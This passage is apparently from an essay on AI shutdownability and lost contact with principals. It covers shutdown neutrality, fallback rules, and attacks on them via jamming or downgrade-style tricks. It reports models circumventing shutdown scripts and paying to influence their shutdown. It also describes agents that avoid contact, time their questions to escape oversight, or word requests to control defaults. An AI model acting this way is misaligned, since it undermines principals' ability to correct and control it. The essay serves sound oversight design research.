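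Whether these results cover lost contact depends on the fallback rule. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that the method treats an interruption as a change inside the agent, not in its environment. If separate software takes over a drone and lands it when the link drops, that counts as an interruption, and the landings would not teach a Q-learning drone to avoid places with poor reception. But if the rule lets the agent proceed on its own judgement, losing contact changes its environment instead, because nobody can refuse its requests any more. Q-learning would then teach the agent with the bonus of 12 that it scores higher out of contact.

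Orseau and Armstrong also leave out interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as one every night at 2 am. People would want the agent to prepare for these, and Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution. The furniture workshop owner's flight is a similar case, since it was presumably in a calendar. An agent that acts as if the owner will always be available has no reason to ask questions before take-off.

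### Making contact and absence incomparable

Compensation makes two outcomes equally good, whereas *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes making them incomparable. Thornley calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

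Suppose a short trajectory and a long one each earn the user $100. If the agent considers them equally good, an extra dollar on the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown. If it considers them incomparable, even an extra million dollars gives it no such reason. This incomparability is much stronger than that between the timber offers, where a price cut of more than $600 was enough to make one offer preferable.

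Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. The agent therefore picks a trajectory length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length. In practice, most actions only change the odds of an early or late shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will choose among these actions by maximising expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths, much as a person might act if they were certain that they couldn't affect when they would die.

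Designers could apply this to contact by replacing trajectory length with a record of when the agent could reach its principal. Thornley mentions a suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that such conditions could be useful wherever an agent should have preferences within a context but not between contexts.

Suppose the agent with the bonus of 12 can ask its principal in the morning or wait until the principal is on a plane. Waiting lowers its utility by 0.1 whether or not it gets an answer.

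| | If the principal answers | If not | Chance of an answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in the morning | 13.2 | 14 | 90% | 13.28 |
| Ask after take-off | 13.1 | 13.9 | 10% | 13.82 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and waits. A neutral agent ignores how likely it is to get an answer and asks in the morning, because waiting is worse in both columns.

The proposal is somewhat less appealing for contact than for shutdown. Thornley argues that a simple condition is easier to train than one that depends on complex human preferences, and the length of a trajectory is simple. Contact is harder to define. For example, it is unclear whether a principal counts as in contact if they are asleep beside a ringing phone, or if they reply an hour after the deadline. The agent will be neutral only about contact as its designers define it.

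### The training experiments

*Towards shutdownable agents* tests the proposal on small agents that collect coins in a grid and on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each agent goes through a series of 32 rounds that look the same to it. Its reward for choosing a trajectory length shrinks each time it repeats that choice in the series. It can't see its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random. The reward also depends on how well the agent did compared with the best possible result for that length, so a longer trajectory doesn't get a higher reward just because it has room for more coins.

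The grid agents learned to vary the length fairly well, scoring 0.75 and 0.77 out of 1 for randomness under two training algorithms. In new grids, they also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did, which surprised the researchers.

The researchers trained the language models on 2,048 prompts offering short and long trajectories. They then gave the models 500 prompts of a new kind, in which a model could choose to make a later shutdown more likely. This choice raised its expected score but lowered its score for every trajectory length, so a neutral model should have rejected it.

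| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long trajectory | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging, because the training data did not include the second kind of prompt. But the models still paid with an average probability of 23–30%, whereas a fully neutral model would never pay. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the model could influence a human overseer to delay its shutdown, training lowered the rate from 91% to 47%.

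The method also relies on random choice, which language models are bad at. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that even leading models fail to sample properly from simple distributions. When writing multiple-choice questions, for example, they strongly favoured "C". The training evidently corrected this for short, labelled options, since both models ended up close to 50%. But the researchers read those probabilities directly from the models rather than having them write out answers, so an agent that reasons at length before choosing might be less random. Designers could give the agent a random number from an outside source.

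### Whether the gaps survive planning

An agent that plans ahead might notice that its incomplete preferences expose it to money pumps, and complete them to protect itself. If it came to prefer long trajectories or being out of contact, it would no longer be neutral. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by sticking to a plan instead, and that designers only need this to be possible, even if some philosophers consider it irrational. Designers would still have to train the agent to do it.

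Thornley also says that these agents' preferences will be complete once they are in use. This is less worrying than it sounds, because almost any real action leaves some chance of shutdown at many different times, so the agent seldom has to choose between two known shutdown times. It needs to keep ignoring how likely each time is, and an agent with complete preferences can do that. The test with 500 new prompts is therefore more informative than the 50% figures, and its results were more mixed.

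### What the agent gives up

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that neutrality makes agents perform worse. In one example, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the extra steps would lead to a fortune. Its usefulness score stays perfect because the score compares each trajectory only with others of the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that the total number of coins would be a more intuitive measure, but rewarding that would teach agents to prefer longer trajectories.

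Making agents neutral about contact mainly worsens the behavior of those that didn't need fixing, because it removes a good reason to seek contact along with the bad reasons to avoid it. The agent without a bonus would have given up as much as 4 to reach its principal, but after compensation it gives up nothing.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as serious as those who raise it believe. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models got around a shutdown script in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by adding an explanation of how to comply to the instruction. A plain instruction to stay reachable might therefore achieve a lot without any new theory.

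Another of Thorstad's arguments applies less well to lost contact. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk but still drop it when told to. Thorstad suggests that an agent may similarly prefer to keep running, but change its preference when someone asks it to stop, because the request is evidence that carrying on could do harm. A principal who has gone out of range makes no request, and the agent can infer very little from their silence.

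### Why a neutral agent leaves the link exposed

Suppose a power company uses a drone to inspect its lines, and each completed inspection is worth $40. Someone tries to jam the drone's radio on every flight and succeeds 20% of the time. When that happens, the drone flies home and the flight is worth nothing. The drone can switch between radio frequencies during the flight, which uses $1 of battery life and halves the chance that the jamming succeeds.

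Without switching, the company makes an average of 0.8 × $40 = $32 per flight. With switching, it makes 0.9 × $40 − $1 = $35, so the drone should switch. But under utility indifference, a lost link counts as much as a working one, so the drone compares $40 with $39 and declines. An agent that treats having and losing contact as incomparable also declines, because switching leaves it $1 worse off whether or not the link works. Neither would switch even if it cost only one cent, whereas a drone whose only goal was to complete inspections would pay the full $1.

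The jammer benefits from this. Suppose each successful attempt is worth $25 to them and each attempt costs $4. At a 20% success rate they make an average of $1 per attempt, and at 10% they lose $1.50 and would probably stop. The neutral drone doesn't aim to lose its link, but the attack is profitable because the drone won't spend a dollar.

A neutral agent can make losing contact more likely to save a little money, even when this costs its owner much more. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that an AI given a simple form of compensation would dismantle its shutdown button if it found even a slightly beneficial use for the parts. If turning off the drone's backup radio saved ten cents and raised the chance of jamming to 40%, the neutral drone would turn it off, and the company would lose $7.90 per flight.

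Soares and colleagues prove the equivalent result for shutdown, showing that their agent won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to ensure that the machinery it builds will obey a shutdown command. They also want an agent to repair broken safety measures, and Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the switch among the technique's aims. But an agent that behaves exactly as if the button will never be pressed won't use any resources to keep the button working. Thornley avoids this conflict by focusing on whether an agent allows shutdown and setting repair aside. That is a reasonable limit for a theory of shutdown, but when contact is lost, repair is much of what the principal needs.

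The same gap appears when an agent delegates. In a comment below *Towards shutdownable agents*, someone who is apparently one of the researchers accepts that neutrality alone doesn't stop an agent from creating subagents that resist shutdown. The commenter argues that exact copies would also be neutral and that the agent wouldn't spend resources to hide what it was doing. This is less reassuring about losing contact, because even a perfectly neutral subagent may have no way to ask anyone a question, as in Claude Code, and a neutral agent will still delegate to it if that uses slightly fewer resources.

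### Paying for maintenance

One remedy is to give the agent a separate duty to maintain the link. Rewarding the agent when the link stays up won't achieve this while the agent remains neutral. If the company adds $20 to the drone's score for every flight that keeps its link, the compensation adds the same $20 to flights that lose it. The drone then compares $60 with $59 and still declines to switch frequencies. If the company exempted the reward from compensation, the drone would switch, but it would also have a reason to avoid useful flights in areas with poor reception, or to stop its operator from disconnecting.

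The company can reward the maintenance itself. Suppose it adds $2 to the drone's score whenever the drone switches frequencies, whether or not the link survives. If the link holds, switching is then worth $41 and not switching is worth $40. If the link fails, the values are $1 and $0. The drone therefore switches, and it remains neutral about whether the link survives.

Soares and colleagues distrust added rewards and penalties of this kind because an agent that wants to deceive people will look for a form of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. Their objection has less force for a neutral agent, whose only reason to neglect the link is to save money. But the drone would still choose the cheapest action that counted as switching. Because the company rewards switching whether or not it works, the drone would keep doing it after the jammer had found a way around it, and would have no reason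 to look for something better.

Removing the limit on the resources an agent can use to protect its shutdown behaviour wouldn't help. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve this behaviour "at all costs" might waste valuable resources checking it again and again. But if there is a limit, an outsider who knows it can try to make protection require slightly more than the limit allows.

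The training experiments suggest another difficulty. In one control test, influencing shutdown improved the model's score for every trajectory length, just as the $2 reward makes switching better with or without contact. Qwen correctly favoured influencing shutdown, but Llama remained reluctant, apparently because it had learned to leave shutdown alone even when it had a legitimate reason to influence it. A model like that might neglect the maintenance it was paid to do.

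### Protecting the link from outside the agent

The company could instead take the decision away from the agent. If the radio switched frequencies automatically, the company would pay its dollar and make $35 per flight whatever the agent preferred. This would also help meet some of the conditions in *Human Control* (2023), which proves that utility indifference keeps an agent obedient only if, among other things, the agent loses nothing by being cautious and can still obey later, however it behaved earlier. An agent that doesn't control its radio can't make itself unreachable by neglecting it.

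Neutrality makes this arrangement easier to enforce. The company can stop the neutral drone from turning off its backup radio by deducting anything more than ten cents from its score for doing so. A small deduction would not have stopped the agent with a bonus of 12, which would have given up as much as 80 to be out of contact for a hundred decisions. With a neutral agent, the outside system still has to withstand jammers, but not an agent with a strong incentive to lose contact.

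A radio can detect interference, but it can't tell that the workshop's owner is about to board a plane or that the agent will soon have an important question. The agent may know both, but a neutral agent won't make any effort to ask early. The workshop could set its calendar software to require a list of open decisions from the agent two hours before each flight. That would work for the timber order if the agent had both offers by then.

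## Fallback designs compared

Contact will sometimes fail however well a company protects the link, so the agent needs a default action. Someone can gain from any fixed default that the principal would not always have chosen, including stopping. Suppose the workshop's agent reorders from supplier A whenever it can't reach the owner, who would have picked A 40% of the time. Losing contact raises A's chance of getting the order from 40% to 100%, which benefits anyone whose only goal is for A to get it. That includes the agent itself if its objective rewards only orders from A. If the principal would always have chosen the default, nobody gains, but then the agent had no reason to ask.

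If the fallback chooses at random with the owner's own odds, as suggested earlier, someone who knows only those odds gains nothing by triggering it, but someone who knows more still can. For example, if A hears that the owner has a rush job this week and will almost certainly pick B, the fallback's 40% chance of picking A is a big improvement for A.

This limit doesn't imply that anyone with those interests exists or can influence the trigger. A designer can also make the earlier condition, p × (D − P) > c, harder to meet by bringing D closer to P, lowering p, or making it more likely that someone notices the attempt, which raises c.

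The table compares seven designs on these terms. The entries are judgements based on the earlier cases and the examples below, not measurements.

| Design | Against an outsider | Against the agent | Cost in ordinary failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | Leaves only delay to gain | Works unless the agent would rather not do the task | High if delay does harm |
| Last approved plan, with an expiry | Limits how long the gain lasts | Works unless the agent got a very broad plan approved | Low at first, higher as the plan goes out of date |
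| Defaults graded by reversibility | Leaves close decisions, and those the principal notices too late | Depends on who decides what is reversible | Low for reversible actions, otherwise that of stopping |
| Expiry counted as refusal | Helps anyone who wants a refusal | Works if the agent can't exploit the wording or keep asking | Good requests lapse |
| Second contact route or deputy | Makes the trigger harder to cause, but a lenient deputy is a new target | Weak if the agent can choose whom to ask | Low, apart from staffing |
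| Trigger and clock the agent can't set | Little help if someone really causes the trigger | Prevents false claims and short deadlines | Some genuine emergencies end in a stop |
| Later review of every use | Raises the risk of getting caught | Works only if the findings affect the agent | Reviewers' time |

### Making the default worth less

Stopping is the simplest way to make a default less valuable to exploit, but it helps anyone who wants delay, as the protesters with traffic cones did. An agent that follows the last approved plan can keep working, and an expiry date limits what anyone gains from keeping it on an old plan. Suppose the owner has approved weekly orders from A, and A makes an extra $300 for each week the agent keeps ordering after the owner would have switched. If the owner is out of contact for eight of those weeks, A gains $2,400 from a plan with no end date but only $600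 from one that expires after two weeks. If cutting the owner off costs A $1,000, only the open-ended plan is worth exploiting. Once the plan expires, the agent needs another default, and if that default is to stop, a rival who wants the workshop to run out of timber only has to wait two weeks.

An approval can also go out of date because the facts change, as in five of the advisories that Santos-Grueiro reviewed. Tsipursky argues in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* that a new quantity or delivery address should cancel an employee's approval of a purchase. Tsipursky also argues that a permission for one narrow action is easier to audit if it lasts five minutes rather than all afternoon.

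This works well for a single payment while the employee is at their desk. It works less well for a plan that has to last through the owner's flight, because a supplier could cancel the approval by changing a detail of its offer. The agent would then follow whatever fallback rule comes after the approval.

Grading defaults by reversibility lets the agent proceed when the principal can undo the action, and makes it stop otherwise. Suppose the agent orders from A, but the owner can cancel for $50 after landing. The owner will cancel whenever B would have been better by more than $50. If the owner prefers B 60% of the time, and by less than $50 in one in six of those cases, A keeps the order 50% of the time, compared with 40% if the owner had chosen. A's gain from the default falls from $1,200 to $200. An attempt to trigger the default with an even chance of success is worth $100, less than the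 $150 it costs.

But if A can keep the owner out of contact until the cancellation period ends, the gain goes back up to $1,200. The agent also shouldn't decide what counts as reversible. Moving a customer table to the recycle bin looks reversible, but it isn't if the bin empties every night.

Counting an expired request as a refusal lets the agent drop the request and do something else. In *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, Cloudflare's guide for developers building agents on its platform, an example expense claim can wait seven days for approval. If nobody answers by then, the job ends with an error and the expense isn't processed. The guide also shows how to schedule a reminder after four hours and a referral to a manager after a day.

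The effect of a refusal depends on how the agent words the request. If "Shall I renew the contract?" expires unanswered, the contract ends, but if "Shall I cancel the contract?" expires unanswered, it continues. An agent that writes its own questions can therefore choose the default outcome, unless the company specifies what happens to the contract when nobody answers.

The agent might also keep asking. If each request has a 5% chance of a careless yes from someone in a hurry, ten requests have a 40% chance of getting at least one. A limit on repeated requests would prevent this, though it would also block some worthwhile ones.

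### Making the trigger harder to cause

A second way to reach the owner helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose A can block the owner's email half the time and their phone a fifth of the time. If the two are independent, A can block both only 10% of the time, and the attempt is worth $120 instead of the $600 it would be worth with email alone. But if the owner reads email only on that phone, a flat battery would cut off both.

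A deputy can answer when the owner can't, but may choose differently. If the owner would pick A 40% of the time and the deputy 70%, A gains an average of $600 from each order that goes to the deputy. If attempts to block the owner work half the time, each is worth an average of $300 to A and is still profitable. An agent that prefers A could also wait to ask until the deputy is on duty. The owner can reduce both problems by telling the deputy how much a day's delay costs, or by letting the deputy approve only small orders.

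An agent that can't set the deadline can't propose 60 seconds, as Codex's agent could, but it can still ask its question late. To prevent this, the workshop could let the agent proceed only if its question reached the owner's phone at least eight hours before the deadline. An agent that asked at two o'clock about an order due at six would then have to stop, so asking late would not help it proceed.

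The drawback is that the agent would also have to stop if an offer arrived at noon and expired at six. The workshop could make an exception if the agent asked within ten minutes of the offer's arrival, as recorded by the mail server. A supplier could exploit the exception by sending offers late, so the workshop might also refuse offers that leave the owner too little time.

### Catching manipulation afterwards

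Reviewing every use of the fallback rule raises the expected cost of trying to exploit it. Suppose reviewers catch A in one of every ten attempts, and the workshop then stops buying from A, which costs A $5,000 in future profit. The review adds an expected $500 to the $150 cost of each attempt, so an attempt worth $600 would now lose money on average.

But reviewers will also suspect innocent people. If 10 of 1,000 uses of the fallback involved manipulation, and the reviewers' test flagged 90% of those and 5% of accidents, they would flag 9 manipulated uses and about 50 accidents. Dropping a supplier after a single flag would therefore usually be unfair. Waiting for a pattern over many orders would be fairer, but it would let early attempts succeed.

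Tsipursky recommends recording which agent made the request, what it had permission to do, who decided, and which version of the transaction that person saw. Someone other than the agent should keep this record. Cursor's log shows that even such a record isn't enough if the software records a decision that nobody made.

Review deters the agent only if the findings affect it, for example if its developers use them in training or to restrict its permissions. If its training never penalises manipulation that reviewers discover, it has no reason to avoid leaving evidence.

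### Checking whether the trigger is genuine

Web browsers once had a fallback rule that attackers could trigger. Browsers and websites encrypt their connections with TLS, the successor to an older protocol called SSL, and normally use the newest version that both support. Connections to some old servers failed when the browser offered a newer version, so browsers retried with older versions, down to SSL 3.0, which was nearly 18 years old by 2014.

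Web browsers used a fallback rule that retried failed connections with weaker encryption. In *This POODLE Bites*, Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014) pointed out that someone who controlled the network could make connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, then exploit a flaw in SSL 3.0 to steal the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. The attack, which they called POODLE, could work even if both the browser and the website supported a much safer protocol.

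Turning off SSL 3.0 would have prevented the POODLE attack, but Möller (2014) wrote in *This POODLE bites*, Google's public announcement, that this would cause significant compatibility problems. Google recommended a signal called TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, which a browser includes when it retries with an older version of the protocol. A server that supports a newer version refuses the connection, because the fallback was unnecessary. An attacker can't remove the signal undetected, because the browser and server check that their records of the messages match before they finish connecting.

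The signal works because the server can check whether it is outdated, which an attacker can't change. The browser needed the fallback only for outdated servers, but it could detect only a failed connection, which an attacker could also cause.

An agent could send a similar signal. When the timber agent orders without an answer, it could mark the order as a fallback, and the workshop's payment system could check whether the question had reached the owner's phone. In Cursor's case, the program that displayed the questions could have reported that they were still on the screen. Drones can also check their triggers. Eldosouky and colleagues describe an earlier technique that uses several GPS receivers mounted a known distance apart. A false signal gives all the receivers the same position, so the measured distance between them falls to almost zero.

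*TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015), which made the signal a proposed internet standard, explains some of its limits. Browsers don't have to send it, and a server's refusal doesn't prove an attack, because an ordinary network fault can also cause an unnecessary fallback. Moeller and Langley also accept leaving the signal out when a new version of TLS has just come into use, since a slightly older version may be better than no connection.

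The signal also works only if both sides have been updated to use it, and it doesn't make SSL 3.0 any safer for a server that supports nothing newer. An attacker can still block the connection. The user then gets no page instead of an insecure one, which is usually better but still suits an attacker who wanted an outage.

For agents, the more serious limit is that an outsider can often cause the condition that triggers the fallback. If the outsider floods the owner's inbox until the owner stops reading it, the payment system will correctly confirm that the owner didn't see the question. Incomparable options are also a problem because no other system already has the agent's ranking of them, although an auditor with fixed weights could recompute it.

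The internet's standards body eventually removed much of the fallback. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) prohibited falling back to those two versions and declared the fallback signal obsolete, because TLS 1.3 has its own way of detecting a downgrade. Moriarty and Farrell accepted that some old systems would no longer be able to connect. An agent's designers can't remove the need for a fallback so easily, because owners will always be unreachable at times, such as during flights, whereas old servers eventually go out of use.

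### Choosing at random

An outsider can't rely on a default that is chosen at random. Suppose an attack gains 10 if the agent proceeds, loses 2 if it doesn't, and costs 1 either way. If the agent proceeds with probability r, the attacker expects

10r − 2(1 − r) − 1 = 12r − 3.

The attacker therefore loses on average when r is below 0.25. At r = 0.5 they gain 3 on average, and at r = 0.2 they lose 0.6.

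In general, the threshold is the attacker's cost plus loss, divided by the attacker's gain plus loss. If later review raises the attacker's loss from 2 to 8, the threshold rises from 0.25 to (1 + 8) / (10 + 8) = 0.5, so the company can let the agent proceed twice as often.

A low r encourages anyone who wants the agent to stop. Suppose a competitor gains 6 if the agent stops and nothing if the agent proceeds, and spends 1 to set off the trigger. At r = 0.2 the competitor makes 6 × 0.8 − 1 = 3.8 on average, and the attack becomes unprofitable only when r is above about 0.83. No single value of r deters both attackers, so the company has to decide which attacker is more likely or more harmful.

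Randomness is more effective against an agent that wants to act alone. In the off-switch calculation, the agent with a private bonus of 12 expected 14 if it proceeded alone and 13.2 if it asked. If it could proceed only 90% of the time when alone, it would expect 12.6 and prefer to ask. If it could proceed 60% of the time or less, no bonus for acting would make the principal's absence attractive, provided asking carries no penalty, because the principal would have approved 60% of the actions anyway. An agent that dislikes the task would still prefer the principal to be absent.

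This protection leaves the principal worse off when an absence is accidental. In the same example, proceeding is then worth an average of 2 to the principal and stopping is worth 0. The average falls to 1.2 at r = 0.6 and to 0.5 at r = 0.25.

A separate system should make the draw. An agent that makes its own could misreport the result, or draw again until it gets the one it wants. Even at r = 0.2, five draws would give it a 67% chance of being allowed to proceed at least once. The system should therefore draw only once per decision, however often the agent asks. Language models are also poor at choosing randomly, and an outsider who could predict or influence the agent's choice would no longer be taking a gamble.

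The result of each draw has to stay secret until the agent needs it, but the odds should be public. Otherwise, an attacker who overestimates r may attack when it isn't worthwhile.

Secrecy takes away some of the predictability that makes fallback rules useful. The owner can't know before boarding whether the workshop will have timber next week, and can't easily explain to two customers why the agent treated their identical orders differently. An engineer can't test the rule by running it once, and an auditor who knows only the odds can't tell whether any single decision followed the rule. Over 100 uses with r = 0.2, anything from about 12 to 28 decisions to proceed would be normal.

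The company can solve the auditor's problem by making all the draws in advance and giving the auditor a sealed copy to open later. It could also let the owner see the draw before the flight, but then the owner, or anyone who reads the owner's messages, could reveal it.

### Emergencies the agent created

Police in the United States generally need a warrant to search a home, but they can enter without one in certain emergencies, such as when someone inside is about to destroy evidence. This resembles a fallback rule, with the emergency as the trigger and the search as the default action. Courts have had to decide when the police can rely on an emergency that they helped create. SCOTUSblog, which covers the Supreme Court, explains that the warrant requirement would mean little if the police could avoid it by creating emergencies.

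In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kentucky v. King* (2011), police officers followed a suspected drug dealer into an apartment building. They smelled marijuana outside one of two apartments, banged on its door and shouted that they were police. They heard movement inside, concluded that someone was about to destroy evidence, and kicked the door in. The dealer was in the other apartment, but the officers found drugs and arrested Hollis King, who was later sentenced to 11 years in prison.

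The knock may well have caused the movement, but that alone can't settle the matter. People rarely destroy valuable drugs unless they fear the police, so the police nearly always cause this kind of emergency in some sense. Lower courts had therefore added further tests, and the Supreme Court rejected four of them:

- Did the officers create the emergency in bad faith, to avoid getting a warrant? The Court said that an officer's motive generally doesn't make an otherwise justified search illegal.
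- Could they reasonably have foreseen that their conduct would create it? The Court thought this too unpredictable. If a suspect might be in any of 20 apartments and an officer knocks on one at random, it is hard to say how foreseeable the destruction of evidence would be.
- Did they already have enough evidence and time to get a warrant? The Court replied that the police can have good reasons to wait, such as wanting to ask for consent or gather more evidence.
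- Did they depart from good police practice? The Court said that this gave officers no clear guidance and let judges decide matters that belong to the police.

King proposed asking whether the officers' conduct would have led a reasonable person to believe that they were about to enter no matter what. The Court rejected this test too, because officers wouldn't know how loudly they were allowed to knock.

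The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the police can rely on an emergency unless they created it by violating or threatening to violate the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Knocking on a door is lawful, so the officers could rely on what they heard.

Justice Ginsburg dissented, warning that police could now "knock, listen, then break the door down" even when they had plenty of time to get a warrant. In her view, the emergency has to exist when the police arrive. These officers could have kept watch on the apartment while applying for a warrant, and nothing suggested the people inside were worried about the police before the knock.

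Applied to agents, the majority's rule would permit the most likely kind of manipulation. An agent that waits until its owner's plane has taken off before asking a question breaks no rule, unless its designers wrote one about when to ask. Ginsburg's approach would catch this, but also harmless cases. If an agent asks a supplier for a quote and receives an offer that expires in two hours, it has prompted the urgency without doing anything wrong.

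Some of the tests that the Court rejected would work better for agents than for police officers. A company can rerun an agent with a different default action and see whether it still asks late, whereas nobody can replay a police search to find out an officer's motive. Foreseeability is easier to judge if the owner's flight was in a calendar that the agent had read. Reviewers can check the log for when the agent had both offers and could have asked. The objection about good practice largely disappears because the agent's designers decide what good practice is.

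The Court's defence of waiting still has some merit. A coding agent that reads more files before it asks may ask a better question, so a company shouldn't treat every delay as manipulation.

The comparison has other limits. The Fourth Amendment protects people from the state, whereas a fallback rule mainly protects the principal from their own agent. The majority also put much of the responsibility on the occupants, who could have ignored the knock or refused to let the police in, but an owner on a plane has no such choice. Courts have to apply one rule to every police force, while a company can choose a strict rule for large payments and a loose one for file names.

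The U.S. Supreme Court had only assumed there was an emergency. When the case returned to Kentucky's supreme court, Schroder (2012) wrote for the court in *Hollis Deshaun King v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* that the state had failed to show that anyone was about to destroy evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, notes that the officer who testified had repeatedly called the destruction only "possible". The Congressional Research Service's *Warrantless, Police-Triggered Exigent Searches* (2011) had suggested that courts might start to demand stronger proof of an emergency.

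Demanding stronger proof may also be more practical for agents than arguing about who caused the trigger. A company can require records from the phone and email systems showing that the agent tried both and got no answer before it uses its fallback rule. The agent could not use the rule just because the owner might have been busy.
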